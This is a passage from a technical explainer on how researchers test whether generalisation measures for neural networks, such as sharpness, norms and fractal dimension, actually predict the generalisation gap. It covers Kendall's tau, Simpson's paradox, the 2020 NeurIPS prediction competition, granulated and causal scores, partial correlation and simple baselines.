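| 1 | 0.851 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.714 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.438 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.241 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The gaps in this family therefore seem to have a standard deviation of about 4 points. In a family with a quarter of that spread, an equally accurate measure would have a τ of 0.30 instead of 0.71. Spread also affects τ within the grid. With 2 points of noise, the oracle's average τ is 0.72 when only depth varies but 0.36 when only width varies, because width changes the gap less.

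Noise in the gap also lowers τ. If each network's gap had independent noise of 0.3 points, about the sampling error with 10,000 test images, a measure that matched the true gaps perfectly would have a τ of about 0.95 when s is 4.1 points and 0.66 when s is half a point. Using the same test images for every network reduces this effect because the networks share some of the sampling error. Retraining with a different random seed adds more variation, which some studies filter out before scoring a measure.

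A τ of 0.5 in one study may therefore come from a better measure than a τ of 0.7 in another. Researchers can also raise τ by widening the family, for instance by training some networks on partly random labels, which produces very large gaps that are easy to tell apart. Calculating τ for a noisy oracle, with the same amount of noise in each family, shows such differences between families.

### How pooling can reverse a correlation

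Combining groups of networks can change the sign of τ even when there is no noise at all. Suppose a researcher measures the sharpness and test error of three networks from each of two architectures:

| Architecture | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10% |
| A | 20 | 11% |
| A | 30 | 12% |
| B | 40 | 5% |
| B | 50 | 6% |
| B | 60 | 7% |

Within each architecture, sharper networks always have higher error, so τ is 1. Pooling all six networks gives 15 pairs. The six pairs that share an architecture are in the right order, but the nine pairs that combine an A with a B are in the wrong order, because every B network is sharper but has lower error than every A network. The pooled τ is therefore (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

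Pooled τ averages the agreement within groups and between groups, weighted by the number of pairs. As the number of groups grows, comparisons between groups dominate. With ten large groups of equal size, only about a tenth of all pairs come from the same group. In the grid of 2,187 networks, each network differs in exactly one hyperparameter from just 14 others, or 0.6% of the possible comparisons. The overall τ therefore gives very little information about what happens when a single hyperparameter changes. Jiang and colleagues also report Ψ, which uses only pairs of networks that differ in one hyperparameter.

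Sadrtdinov and colleagues found a similar problem in real networks, even after matching their training losses. They trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with one learning rate, then continued training from the same checkpoint with several smaller ones. Among networks that shared a checkpoint, sharper networks tended to have higher test error, but comparing networks from different checkpoints could break or reverse this correlation.

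The pooled and separate correlations are both correct. In the example, low sharpness is a good guide for choosing a learning rate for architecture A, but a poor one for choosing among all six networks, because the least sharp network has twice the error of the best one.

### The 2020 prediction competition

A measure can be tested on several families of networks to avoid relying on just one. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest that did this. Participants submitted code that computed a generalisation measure for any trained network, with the error gap as the target. The organisers ran the code on several collections of networks, called tasks. Participants could download Tasks 1 and 2 (there was no Task 3). The remaining tasks were private. Tasks 4 and 5 determined the public leaderboard, and Tasks 6 to 9 decided the winner.

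| Task | Type of network | Images | Settings that varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | VGG-like (stacked convolutional layers, then fully connected ones) | CIFAR-10 | Width, depth, dropout, weight decay, batch size |
| 2 | Network-in-Network (similar to the 2019 family) | SVHN | Depth, dropout, weight decay, batch size |
| 4 | Convolutional, with batch normalisation | Part of CINIC-10 (ten classes) | Parameter count, depth, order of layer widths, weight decay, learning rate, batch size |
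| 5 | As Task 4, without batch normalisation | Part of CINIC-10 | As Task 4 |
| 6 | Network-in-Network | Flowers (102 classes) | Width, depth, dropout, weight decay, learning rate, batch size |
| 7 | Network-in-Network with added fully connected layers | Pets (37 classes) | Depth, fully connected layers, dropout, weight decay, batch size |
| 8 | VGG-like | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Width, depth, dropout, learning rate, batch size |
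| 9 | Network-in-Network | CIFAR-10 | Width, depth, dropout, weight decay, batch size |

The tasks covered more kinds of networks and data than the 2019 family, and Tasks 6, 7 and 9 included data augmentation. Two networks with the same architecture and regularisation could both reach 100% training accuracy but differ by up to 20 percentage points in test accuracy.

The organisers ranked entries by conditional mutual information, which is how much knowing a measure's ranking of two networks reduces uncertainty about the ranking of their generalisation gaps when certain hyperparameters are already known. For each task, they took the lowest value over different choices of known hyperparameters. They then averaged these values across tasks and multiplied the result by 100. The score ignores direction, so a measure that ranks every pair backwards gets the same score as one that ranks every pair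 correctly.

The winners, Natekar and Sharma, scored 22.92 on the final tasks. Their measure used the consistency and robustness of a network's internal representations, the outputs of its hidden layers. Another participant, Vashisht (2020), had a final score of 6.51, which an organiser confirmed in the competition forum thread *Final leaderboard does not pick my best submission out of the 3*. If either network in a pair is equally likely to have the larger gap, and a measure is equally reliable in both cases, a score of 22.92 corresponds to ranking about 77% of pairs correctly, and 6.51 to about 65%. The winning measure was informative, but far from reliable for any particular pair.

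On the public tasks, the score for sharpness depended heavily on the family of networks. In *explain the baseline behavior*, a participant, charlesmartin14 (2020), reported running the organisers' sharpness baseline and getting 0.104 on Task 2 but only 0.005 on Task 1 (before multiplication by 100). An organiser replied that sharpness was a good predictor for the networks in the 2019 study, which resembled those in Task 2, but not for those in Task 1, which had not existed when they wrote that paper.

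The participant also tried using training accuracy alone, which scored an average of 7.63 on the two public tasks, compared with 5.46 for the sharpness baseline. The organiser explained that it was difficult to train hundreds of varied networks to exactly 100% accuracy, though all of them should have been above 99%. Differences in how well the networks fit the training data therefore helped predict generalisation, which a common stopping point is meant to prevent. The organiser said that accuracy predicted less well than some of the released baselines on the private tasks.

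Changing the task can also change which of two measures scores higher. *Fractal Dimension Generalization Measure* (Alexiev, 2020) tests a measure that compares the complexity of a network's decision boundaries with that of the boundaries between the true classes. On Task 1, the best version of this boundary measure scored 0.041, while a measure of how strongly the network's outputs respond to small changes in the input scored 0.009. On Task 2, the boundary measure scored 0.020 and the sensitivity measure scored 0.031. Some of this difference may be noise, since changing only the number and size of the data batches lowered the boundary measure's Task 1 score from 0.041 to as little as 0.027.

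### A reversal in the competition's networks

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found Simpson's paradox in the networks of Task 2. They grouped the networks of Tasks 1 and 2 by depth and compared two measures with test accuracy. Within each group, the networks varied in settings such as dropout, weight decay and batch size.

One measure is the average logarithm of the layers' squared spectral norms, which describes the scale of the weights. Norm-based bounds suggest it should be lower in better networks. The other, Alpha, is a shape measure from the heavy-tail theory that Yang and colleagues tested on translation models. It is lower when the tail is heavier, so it should also be lower in better networks. Both measures should therefore have a negative τ with test accuracy.

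| Task | Measure | τ within subgroups | Average τ | Trend when pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spectral norm | 0.41 to 0.73 | 0.61 | Rises with accuracy |
| 1 | Alpha | −0.55 to −0.10 | −0.41 | Falls with accuracy |
| 2 | Spectral norm | 0.01 to 0.60 | 0.36 | Falls with accuracy |
| 2 | Alpha | −0.87 to −0.25 | −0.63 | Rises with accuracy |

In Task 2, Alpha behaves as the bounds suggest among networks of the same depth, and the spectral norm does not. Both trends reverse when all the depths are combined, so a researcher who looked only at the pooled data would conclude the opposite.

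Martin and Mahoney conclude that scale measures capture large changes in architecture, such as depth, while shape measures capture the effect of training settings. The evidence for the role of depth is weak, because the reversal appears only in Task 2, which has just three depths. Task 1 also varies depth, but there the spectral norm rises with accuracy in the pooled data too, contrary to the bounds.

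Some subgroups are also very small. One subgroup in Task 2 has only six networks, covering one batch size, three dropout rates and two weight decays. Its τ of −0.87 for Alpha is unlikely to be due to chance, but its τ of 0.47 for the spectral norm could easily be.

In several subgroups, networks that fitted the training data more closely had lower test accuracy, and Martin and Mahoney suggest that these networks were overtrained. In the six-network subgroup, the τ between training accuracy and test accuracy had a magnitude of 0.73, compared with 0.87 for Alpha. In one subgroup of Task 1, however, training accuracy had the stronger correlation, at 0.60 compared with 0.51 for Alpha. Because the networks did not share a training loss, Alpha may predict test accuracy partly because it varies with how closely each network fitted its training data.

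Martin and Mahoney also examined AlphaHat, which multiplies each layer's Alpha by the logarithm of its largest squared singular value and averages the results. With AlphaHat, the reversal in Task 2 disappears, and the average τ within the subgroups is −0.53. They see this as a likely reason for AlphaHat's earlier success on a wide range of published models. In Task 1, however, AlphaHat loses most of Alpha's predictive value. Its τ is between −0.06 and 0.10 in five of the six subgroups and 0.70, the wrong direction, in the sixth.

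### Later work on the same tasks

The organisers released the networks from all the tasks after the competition, and researchers have since used them to test new measures. *Gi and Pal Scores* (2021) proposes two statistics based on how well a network performs on perturbed versions of its training data.

In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) used the tasks to study the distance from an example to the nearest point where the network's prediction changes. One can measure this distance in the input image or in a hidden layer. Large distances should mean good generalisation, but Mouton found that in many cases the distance did not correlate strongly with test performance.

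One possible reason is that the nearest such point often looks identical to the original image but differs from it in ways that natural images do not. Mouton therefore restricted the search to directions that approximate how the training images actually vary. The resulting measure, the constrained margin, was generally more predictive than the other margin measures and outperformed other recent measures on the competition's tasks. It has passed a broader test than a single grid can provide, but all the tasks use small images and convolutional networks without shortcuts between layers. Mouton left out larger architectures such as residual networks because of the computation they require.

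## Separating a measure from the hyperparameters that drive it

Dropout usually makes the generalisation gap smaller, and it also changes many generalisation measures. In a family of networks with different dropout rates, such a measure will correlate with the gap even if it has nothing to do with generalisation. Jiang and colleagues distinguish two causal diagrams that could lie behind a correlation of this kind:

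- hyperparameter → measure → gap: the hyperparameter changes the measure, and the change in the measure changes the gap.
- measure ← hyperparameter → gap: the hyperparameter changes both separately, and the measure has no effect on the gap. The hyperparameter is then a confounder.

Plain τ cannot distinguish the two diagrams. Suppose learning rates of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 produce networks with sharpness 30, 20 and 10 and gaps of 9%, 8% and 7%. τ is 1 under either diagram. To distinguish them, researchers would have to lower the sharpness without changing the learning rate. The gap would then shrink if sharpness is a cause and stay the same if it is not. Researchers can rarely do this, because a measure results from the data, the architecture and the training procedure together, and they cannot set it directly. Most studies instead compare networks that share some of their hyperparameters.

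The confounder may also be a property of the data rather than a hyperparameter. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* gives the example of a support vector machine, where the weight norm is small and mistakes are rare when the two classes lie far apart. The norm predicts the error without affecting it, so requiring a measure to cause the error it predicts could rule out measures that work well in practice.

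### Varying one hyperparameter at a time

The granulated Kendall coefficient, Ψ, reduces confounding by comparing only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter. Jiang and colleagues compute it in three steps:

1. Choose one hyperparameter, such as learning rate, and collect the networks that are identical in every other setting. Compute τ within this small group.
2. Repeat this for every combination of the other settings and average the results. This average is ψ for the learning rate.
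3. Do the same for each hyperparameter. Ψ is the average of all the ψ values.

A hypothetical grid of three depths and three learning rates illustrates the effect. The measure depends only on depth, while the generalisation gap depends mostly on depth and a little on learning rate.

| Depth | Measure | Gap, low rate | Gap, middle rate | Gap, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 12% | 11% | 10% |
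| 4 | 2 | 9% | 8% | 7% |
| 8 | 1 | 6% | 5% | 4% |

The nine networks make 36 pairs. The measure correctly ranks all 27 pairs in which the depths differ. In the other nine, the depths are the same, so the measure is tied and each pair counts as zero. τ is therefore 27/36 = 0.75, which looks high for a measure that depends only on depth.

The groups for ψ are the columns, where only depth varies, and the rows, where only the learning rate varies. The measure ranks each column perfectly, so ψ for depth is 1. It is constant along each row, so ψ for learning rate is 0. Ψ is the average of the two, (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

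Ψ penalises a measure that responds to only one hyperparameter, and the penalty grows with the number of hyperparameters. With seven, such a measure cannot have a Ψ above 1/7, or about 0.14. In the seven-hyperparameter grid of Jiang and colleagues, a measure that captured depth perfectly and ranked networks of equal depth at random would have a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) still uses Ψ instead of a single correlation across all its networks, because large changes in architecture or hyperparameters can dominate that correlation. Its version averages over all the small groups at once instead of first averaging for each hyperparameter. In a full grid, this gives more weight to hyperparameters with fewer values, because they produce more groups.

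A high Ψ does not rule out confounding, although Ψ is usually described as a "causal" score. When learning rate is the setting under study, Ψ prevents differences in depth from creating a correlation, but the learning rate itself still varies within each group. If the learning rate changes the measure and the gap separately, ψ for learning rate can still be 1. A high Ψ does show that the measure moves in the same direction as the gap for many different hyperparameters, which is less likely to happen by coincidence.

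In the same study, Jiang and colleagues computed ψ for the order that practitioners expect for each hyperparameter, such as a smaller gap with more dropout. It was 0.97 for dropout, 0.74 for weight decay, 0.73 for learning rate and 0.65 for batch size, and the average over all seven hyperparameters was 0.59. A formula that added up the settings, each in its expected direction, would thus have a Ψ of about 0.59 without using any information from a trained network.

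### What the measure adds once hyperparameters are known

Conditional mutual information is a second way to look for confounding. It is the information a measure's ranking of networks adds about their generalisation gaps when certain hyperparameters are already known. The organisers of the 2020 competition used it to rank entries.

To compute it, Jiang and colleagues take pairs of networks and note which network has the higher measure and which has the larger gap. They then sort the pairs into groups according to the known hyperparameters. If the learning rate is known, one group contains every pair in which the first network used 0.1 and the second used 0.01. Within each group they calculate how much the first fact reduces uncertainty about the second. Uncertainty here means entropy, which for two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p is

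H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The uncertainty is 1 bit when the outcomes are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The score is the average reduction in uncertainty over the groups divided by the average initial uncertainty, so it lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose that in every group either network is equally likely to have the larger gap, and the measure's ranking is correct 75% of the time. The uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.81, so the score is 0.19. If the measure depends only on the known hyperparameters, it ranks all the pairs in a group the same way, so its ranking adds no information and the score is 0. Parameter count, for example, scored 0.02 with no hyperparameters known and exactly 0 once depth and width were known.

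The final score is the lowest value over all sets of at most two known hyperparameters. With seven hyperparameters there are 29 such sets, including the empty one. The reasoning comes from Verma and Pearl's 1991 algorithm for finding causal diagrams. If the measure tells us nothing more about the gap once we know some set of hyperparameters, those hyperparameters can explain the correlation, and the diagram needs no arrow between measure and gap. The arrow is kept only if no set has this effect.

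The score ignores the direction of the relationship. This is reasonable in a search for any causal link, but a generalisation bound predicts a particular direction, and a relationship in the opposite direction counts against the theory.

The method also cannot take every hyperparameter into account. Once all seven are known for both networks, each group contains a single pair whose order is certain, so the measure has no uncertainty to reduce. Jiang and colleagues stopped at two hyperparameters to limit computation. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* objects that this leaves confounding in place whenever more than two hyperparameters are confounders. If dropout, learning rate and weight decay each shift both the measure and the gap, the third can still create a correlation when any two are known.

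The method also assumes that hyperparameters affect the gap only by changing some property of the trained network, which a suitable measure could capture. If so, a low score suggests that the measure captures the wrong property. A high score could still come from a measure that only correlates closely with the real cause.

### The scores in the 2019 study

Jiang and colleagues applied all three statistics to networks they had trained to the same loss. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for five measures and two noisy oracles.

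| Measure | τ | Ψ | Information, no settings known | Lowest information, up to two known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | 0.219 | 0.036 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.103 | 0.024 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.119 | 0.022 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.174 | 0.054 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.071 | 0.033 |
| Oracle, 2 points of noise | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.413 | 0.164 |
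| Oracle, 5 points of noise | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.152 | 0.050 |

The spectral bound, which multiplies the layers' spectral norms together with some correction terms, did worst. It fell as the gap rose for all seven hyperparameters, when it should have risen. ψ was −0.76 for dropout and −0.67 for learning rate. Jiang and colleagues suggest that dropout increases the weight norms while shrinking the gap, which is unexpected because larger norms should mean more capacity to overfit. They also considered weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, as an explanation. But another measure with the wrong sign, the distance of the weights from their starting values, kept that sign among networks trained without weight decay.

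Path norm's overall correlation with the generalisation gap had the expected sign, and it was the best of the norms in their main comparison. Its success may depend on the training settings, since Zhang and Louis later found that a small change in learning rate or optimiser can reverse how path norm changes with training set size.

The most successful measures were versions of sharpness. For magnitude-aware sharpness, Jiang and colleagues searched for the largest perturbation, relative to the size of each weight, that a network could tolerate before its training error reached 10%. The measure is the inverse of the perturbation's size, so networks that tolerate only small perturbations get high values. The researchers call the measure's predictive power surprising and note that it surpasses the oracle with 2 points of noise.

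Magnitude-aware sharpness beats the noisy oracle only on Ψ. Its τ is much lower than the oracle's, and its lowest information score is a third as large. The oracle probably does worse on Ψ because changing one hyperparameter often changes the gap by only a point or two, and its noise frequently puts such pairs in the wrong order. Sharpness does better on these small steps but worse on networks that differ in many settings at once. Its Ψ of 0.52 is also below the 0.59 that the settings alone would give.

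In the last two columns, information falls sharply for every measure when two hyperparameters are known, but it also falls by 60–67% for the oracles, which are the true gap plus noise. Part of the fall occurs because knowing the hyperparameters already settles the easy comparisons, so a fall is evidence of confounding only if it is much larger than the oracles'. The spectral bound loses 84% of its information and worst-case sharpness loses 81%. Magnitude-aware sharpness loses 69%, about the same as the noisier oracle.

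Gradient noise, the variance of the gradient between batches of training data, loses only 54%. At the end of training, it had the right sign for all seven hyperparameters. It predicts less than sharpness overall, but less of its predictive power seems to depend on any two hyperparameters.

The information score ignores the direction of a relationship, which affected the ranking. A version of the spectral bound that includes the weights' distance from their starting values had a lowest information score of 0.056, slightly above magnitude-aware sharpness at 0.054. But the bound's τ was −0.58, so ranking by this score alone would have put first a measure that consistently varies in the opposite direction from what its theory predicts.

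Jiang and colleagues concluded that sharpness and PAC-Bayes measures were the most promising, that many norm-based measures failed, and that measures of the optimisation process should be studied further. They described Ψ as only a small step towards identifying causes, and expected that varying more hyperparameters would capture causal relations better.

### When one setting produces most of the correlation

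Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues used the same statistics to test prunability in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). Prunability is the smallest share of its weights that a network can keep without its training loss rising by more than 10%, when the smallest weights are removed first. A network that needs few of its weights is simpler in this sense and should generalise better.

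Across 324 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, prunability had a τ of 0.65 with the error gap, but its Ψ was only 0.22. Most of that came from dropout, for which ψ was 0.70. For the other four hyperparameters (width, depth, weight decay and data augmentation), ψ ranged from −0.001 to 0.23 and averaged about 0.10.

Dropout could be a confounder here. It trains a network to work while parts of it are missing, so it could make the network easier to prune and, separately, improve its generalisation. Prunability might also be why dropout helps. The low Ψ does not distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that the high τ is little guide to how well prunability predicts generalisation when other settings change. Kuhn and colleagues consider a direct causal link somewhat less likely because prunability's lowest information score was only 0.032.

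One norm-based measure, the number of layers multiplied by the geometric mean of their squared Frobenius norms, had a τ of 0.42 in the 2019 grid. In the networks of Kuhn and colleagues, its information score was 0.061, almost twice that of prunability, but its τ had the wrong sign, at −0.61. Dropout was again mainly responsible for the wrong sign, and the norm's ψ for dropout was −0.80.

### Partial correlation

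Partial correlation is the correlation left between two quantities after removing the part that a third explains. To find the partial correlation between a measure and the gap given the learning rate, one fits a line that predicts the measure from the learning rate, and another that predicts the gap from the learning rate. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of prediction errors. It follows from the three ordinary correlations:

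partial r = (r_mg − r_mh × r_gh) / √[(1 − r_mh²)(1 − r_gh²)]

Here m is the measure, g the gap and h the hyperparameter. Suppose the hyperparameter correlates at 0.9 with the measure and 0.8 with the gap. If the measure and the gap correlate at 0.72, the numerator is 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, so the hyperparameter accounts for all of the correlation between them. If they correlate at 0.80 instead, the partial correlation is about 0.31.

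Neither result is conclusive. A measure that affects the gap can have a partial correlation near zero if it barely varies among networks with the same hyperparameters. If the learning rate fixes the measure completely, there are no prediction errors left to correlate, and the data fit both causal diagrams equally well. Researchers therefore need several random seeds for each setting, and the differences between seeds must be large compared with the noise in the estimated gap.

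A partial correlation can also stay high without any causal link. It adjusts only for the variables that the researcher includes, and its linear adjustment does not fully remove a hyperparameter's nonlinear effect.

### Fractal dimension and the learning rate

*On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2024) applied these tools to fractal dimension, a measure with proven bounds and high reported correlations. Fractal dimension describes the path that the weights follow near the end of training. Once a network has converged, training continues for another 5,000 steps, and the weights at each step give one point in a cloud.

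The fractal dimension describes how this cloud fills space. One way to estimate it is to join the points with the shortest set of lines and measure how the total length grows as more points are included. If the length grows as n^k for n points, the dimension is 1/(1 − k). For points along a smooth curve, the length stays about the same as points are added, so k is 0 and the dimension is 1. For points that fill a flat square, the length grows as the square root of n, so the dimension is 2. Irregular paths can have dimensions between whole numbers.

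Birdal and colleagues proposed the measure in 2021 using the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between weights. Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli (2023), in *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions*, replaced this with a loss-based distance, the average absolute difference in loss over the training examples. They proved bounds on the gap that grow with the dimension and with a term reflecting how strongly the path depends on the training data. In their experiments, the τ between the loss-based dimension and the accuracy gap was 0.73 for a seven-layer network on handwritten digits and 0.78 for AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10.

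Tan and colleagues repeated the experiments. Both studies used a grid of six learning rates and six batch sizes, with ten random seeds per setting for the smaller networks and one for AlexNet. The target was the accuracy gap for images and the loss gap for the housing data, where the task was to predict house prices. Tan and colleagues added two simple comparisons, the norm of the final weights and the learning rate divided by the batch size. Their values of τ were:

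| Network and data | Euclidean dimension | Loss-based dimension | Weight norm | Learning rate / batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, housing | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 7 layers, housing | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 5 layers, digits | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.81 | −0.84 |
| 7 layers, digits | 0.61 | 0.71 | −0.88 | −0.90 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | −0.14 | −0.91 | −0.91 |

The ratio is known before training starts, so it is not a generalisation measure, but it predicted the gap better than either dimension did on all three image tasks. The ratio was a weak predictor on the housing data, but the weight norm outperformed both dimensions there. The norm is also a problematic measure, because a larger norm went with a larger gap on the housing data but a smaller gap on the image tasks.

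The AlexNet result for the loss-based dimension also failed to replicate. Several networks trained with high learning rates had very high dimensions but small generalisation gaps. Tan and colleagues could not determine why these points were absent from the earlier study.

Ψ did little to reveal the problem. For the seven-layer network on digits, Ψ was 0.90 for the loss-based dimension and −0.91 for the ratio. A quantity computed only from the hyperparameters can therefore have a nearly perfect Ψ when the grid has just two hyperparameters and both affect the gap consistently.

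The learning rate could plausibly affect the dimension directly, because it controls the size of the successive training steps that make up the cloud.

To separate dimension from the hyperparameters, Tan and colleagues computed partial rank correlations between dimension and the generalisation gap, controlling for learning rate, separately for each batch size. AlexNet was trained with only one seed, so the results cover the smaller networks. The table shows how many of the six batch sizes gave a partial τ that was significantly positive, significantly negative or neither, at the 5% level.

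| Network and data | Dimension | Positive | Not significant | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, digits | Euclidean | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 layers, digits | Loss-based | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 layers, digits | Euclidean | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 layers, digits | Loss-based | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 layers, housing | Euclidean | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 layers, housing | Loss-based | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 layers, housing | Euclidean | 1 | 4 | 1 |
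| 7 layers, housing | Loss-based | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the learning rate explains much of the correlation for the Euclidean dimension. They suggest that the loss-based dimension may be the better measure because the learning rate explains its correlation in fewer cases. On the housing data, though, seven of the eight significant results for the loss-based dimension are negative. Once they removed the effect of the learning rate, networks with a higher dimension tended to have smaller gaps. The theory predicts the opposite, and τ in the full grid is positive.

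A non-significant result is only weak evidence that there is no link. Each batch size has 60 networks (six learning rates with ten seeds each), so a partial τ below about 0.17 will usually not be significant at the 5% level.

They also tested for independence with conditional mutual information. For each batch size, they calculated how much information the dimension gave about the gap once the learning rate was known. They then repeatedly shuffled the values among networks with the same learning rate, which destroys any real link between dimension and gap but keeps the effect of the learning rate. If the original mutual information was not unusual compared with the shuffled results, they treated dimension and gap as independent given the learning rate.

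On the digits, 20 of the 24 tests were consistent with independence. On the housing data, 20 of 24 showed dependence, but the test does not measure direction, and the partial correlations suggest that much of the dependence has the wrong sign. The two methods' results differ most for the loss-based dimension of the seven-layer network on digits, where all six partial correlations were significant but only two of the six independence tests showed dependence. The partial correlations may still include some effect of the learning rate, or the independence test may be too weak with only ten networks at each learning rate.

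In another experiment, Tan and colleagues varied the networks' initialisation instead of their hyperparameters. They first trained some networks on randomly labelled data until the networks fitted it, and then trained them on the correct labels. Networks with this adversarial initialisation generalise worse than networks that start from ordinary random weights. All the networks had a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 128, so neither setting could create a correlation between the measure and generalisation.

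Both dimensions should have been higher for the networks that generalised worse. They were higher for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, but for a five-layer network on digits and a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the versions that generalised worse had lower dimensions. Tan and colleagues could not find a pattern that explained when the measure works.

These failures do not contradict the theorems, because the second term in the bounds may be large enough to outweigh the dimension, and nobody has shown how to estimate that term reliably. But the failures do mean that the dimension alone does not reliably predict which network generalises better, even with the learning rate and batch size held fixed.

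### Comparing measures with simple baselines

The ratio in the fractal-dimension study required only a division, but it changed how one should read the other correlations. Every test of a new measure should include simple baselines like this, such as the hyperparameters themselves, the training loss and the norm of the weights. A complicated measure that only matches these baselines may still be interesting, but its correlation with the gap is poor evidence for the theory behind it.

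Kuhn and colleagues compared prunability with the training loss summed over all epochs, which takes almost no extra computation to record during training. With its sign reversed, this sum had a higher τ than prunability (0.71 compared with 0.65) and a slightly higher Ψ. The final training loss had a τ of only 0.02, so small differences in how well the networks fitted their data at the end of training do not explain the result.

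A small example comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on test data. In an online discussion of a toy grokking task, a reader asked whether the weight norm would predict test loss as well as the local learning coefficient did. Others plotted the norm and found that it tracked test loss about equally well, and one participant concluded that the two quantities measured basically the same thing in that setup.

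The exchange compared checkpoints from a few training runs rather than separately trained networks. This makes a good correlation easy to get, because grokking involves one main transition from poor to good test performance, and any quantity that changes at about the same time will appear to predict it. The plots therefore could not show whether the coefficient affected the norm, the norm affected the coefficient, or something else changed both.

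Comparing a measure with a baseline requires cases where they disagree. The participants mentioned one candidate, a small transformer trained to perform linear regression from examples in its input. Late in its training, the local learning coefficient fell while the weight norm rose. During such a period, at most one of the two can track test loss in the expected direction.

Another option is to hold the baseline fixed by intervention. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) did this for grokking, which it proposes to explain through spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly a network's internal representations spread over different directions. The experiments altered the entropy during training by mixing the representations of different examples in a batch. One version also rescaled the weights to keep their norm unchanged, and generalisation still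 came later than usual (p = 0.00005 over 30 runs).

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the change in norm cannot explain the delay. But it does not isolate entropy as the cause. The paper acknowledges that mixing the representations could also disturb the gradients or the optimiser's running averages, and either might delay generalisation. It adds that its authors know of no fully causal test of any proposed mechanism for grokking.

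Baselines are also useful when the aim is to choose a network. Nakai and colleagues used each measure to choose one network from each of 26 sets of trained networks. They defined a network's gap as its training accuracy minus its accuracy on corrupted or perturbed CIFAR-10 images. They scored each choice by its normalised regret, which is 0 for the network with the smallest gap in the set and 1 for the one with the largest.

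| Selection method | Average regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 |
| Size of the gradient with respect to the input | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 |
| Accuracy on uncorrupted validation images | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 |
| Training loss | 0.195 | 0.122–0.275 |
| Calibration error on training data | 0.206 | 0.138–0.283 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 |

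Sharpness was much better than a random choice, but training loss gave most of the same improvement. The intervals for sharpness, validation accuracy and training loss overlap, so it is uncertain whether sharpness is better than these baselines.

Nakai and colleagues removed the part of calibration error that training loss and training error could explain, much as in a partial correlation, and its regret rose from 0.206 to 0.307. Most of its value for choosing networks had therefore come from how closely each network fitted its training data. This conclusion depends on which networks were included. The main analysis used only those with a training loss of at most 0.01, a limit that Nakai and colleagues had not fixed in advance, and some of the comparisons involving calibration reversed when they removed the limit.

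## Width and depth as sources of false correlation

Width and depth are harder to control for than learning rate or dropout because they change the number of weights. Most generalisation measures are sums or products over all the weights, so their values depend on a network's size even before training starts. If size also affects generalisation, a measure can correlate with the generalisation gap only because both depend on size.

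### How norms and noise grow with size

A layer with n inputs and n outputs has n² weights, often initialised at random with mean zero and variance 1/n. Their squares then add up to about n² × 1/n = n, so the layer's Frobenius norm is close to √n. That is about 13.9 at width 192 and 27.7 at width 768, the smallest and largest widths in the grid of Jiang and colleagues. The spectral norm is close to 2 at both widths, by a standard result about large random matrices.

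Multiplying norms over layers magnifies these differences. With six layers, going from width 192 to 768 multiplies the product of squared Frobenius norms by 4⁶ = 4,096. The product of squared spectral norms barely changes with width, but every extra layer multiplies it by about 4. In the same grid, this product is about 4,000 for the shallowest stack of blocks, which has six layers, and about 3 × 10¹⁴ for the deepest, which has 24. Training may partly offset these factors, but a measure that multiplies norms starts with a strong tendency to rise with depth.

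Sharpness depends on network size because the perturbation used to measure it grows with the number of weights. If every weight receives noise with standard deviation 0.01, the total length of the perturbation is 0.01 times the square root of the parameter count, which is 10 for a million weights and 40 for 16 million.

The noise also disturbs a wide layer more. In an n × n layer, noise of size σ per weight has a spectral norm of about 2σ√n. With σ = 0.01, this is 0.28 at width 192 and 0.55 at width 768. The layer's own spectral norm is about 2 at both widths. A wider network may therefore tolerate less noise per weight even if it generalises just as well.

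Making the noise proportional to each weight removes this particular effect. Typical weights shrink as 1/√n, so noise of 10% of each weight has a spectral norm of about 0.2 at either width. In the 2019 results, when only width varied, a PAC-Bayes measure with equal noise on all weights had an average τ of −0.09 with the gap, and one based on proportional noise had 0.20. Removing the effect may explain part of this difference.

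### Splitting hidden units

Random layers only show what happens on average before training. An exact comparison is possible between two networks of different widths that compute the same function. Consider a two-layer network with the output

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x)

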